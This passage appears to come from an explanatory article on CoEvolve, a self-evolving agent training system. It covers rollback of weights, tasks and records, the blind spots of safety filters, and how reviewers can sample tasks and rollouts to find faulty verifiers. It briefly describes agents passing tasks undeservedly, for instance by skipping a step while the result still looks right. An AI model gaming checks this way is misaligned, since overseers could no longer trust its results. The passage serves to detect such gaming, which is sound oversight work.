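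Rollback also has to restore everything the error has changed. In CoEvolve, that means the weights, the task set and the records the explorer reads. If a developer restores only the weights, training on the same faulty tasks will bring the error back. Tang and colleagues' system can withdraw a single lesson when it repeatedly fails to have its expected effect, or when tasks that use it score badly. This is quicker than restoring a whole version, but it leaves the records of runs that followed the lesson, and a model could write the lesson again from those records.

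The safety filters and human review that Yang and colleagues recommend for CoEvolve would also miss some faults. A filter that looks for harmful requests would accept a harmless one with a broken verifier. A person could catch the fault but can't read every task closely, so the choice of tasks to review matters. The boundary signals that lead an agent to waste practice on faulty tasks can help reviewers find them. In the earlier example with 10 faulty tasks in 100, a reviewer who checks ten tasks at random finds one faulty task on average, but finds about six if the ten are chosen from tasks that still get a boundary signal after long practice.

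Such a list leaves out tasks that the agent passes for the wrong reason, because they look mastered. To find those, the reviewer also needs a random sample of successful rollouts. If one success in 100 is undeserved, a sample of about 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The reviewer has to read the agent's actions as well as the result, because the result can be correct even when the agent skipped a step, as in the Spotify task.
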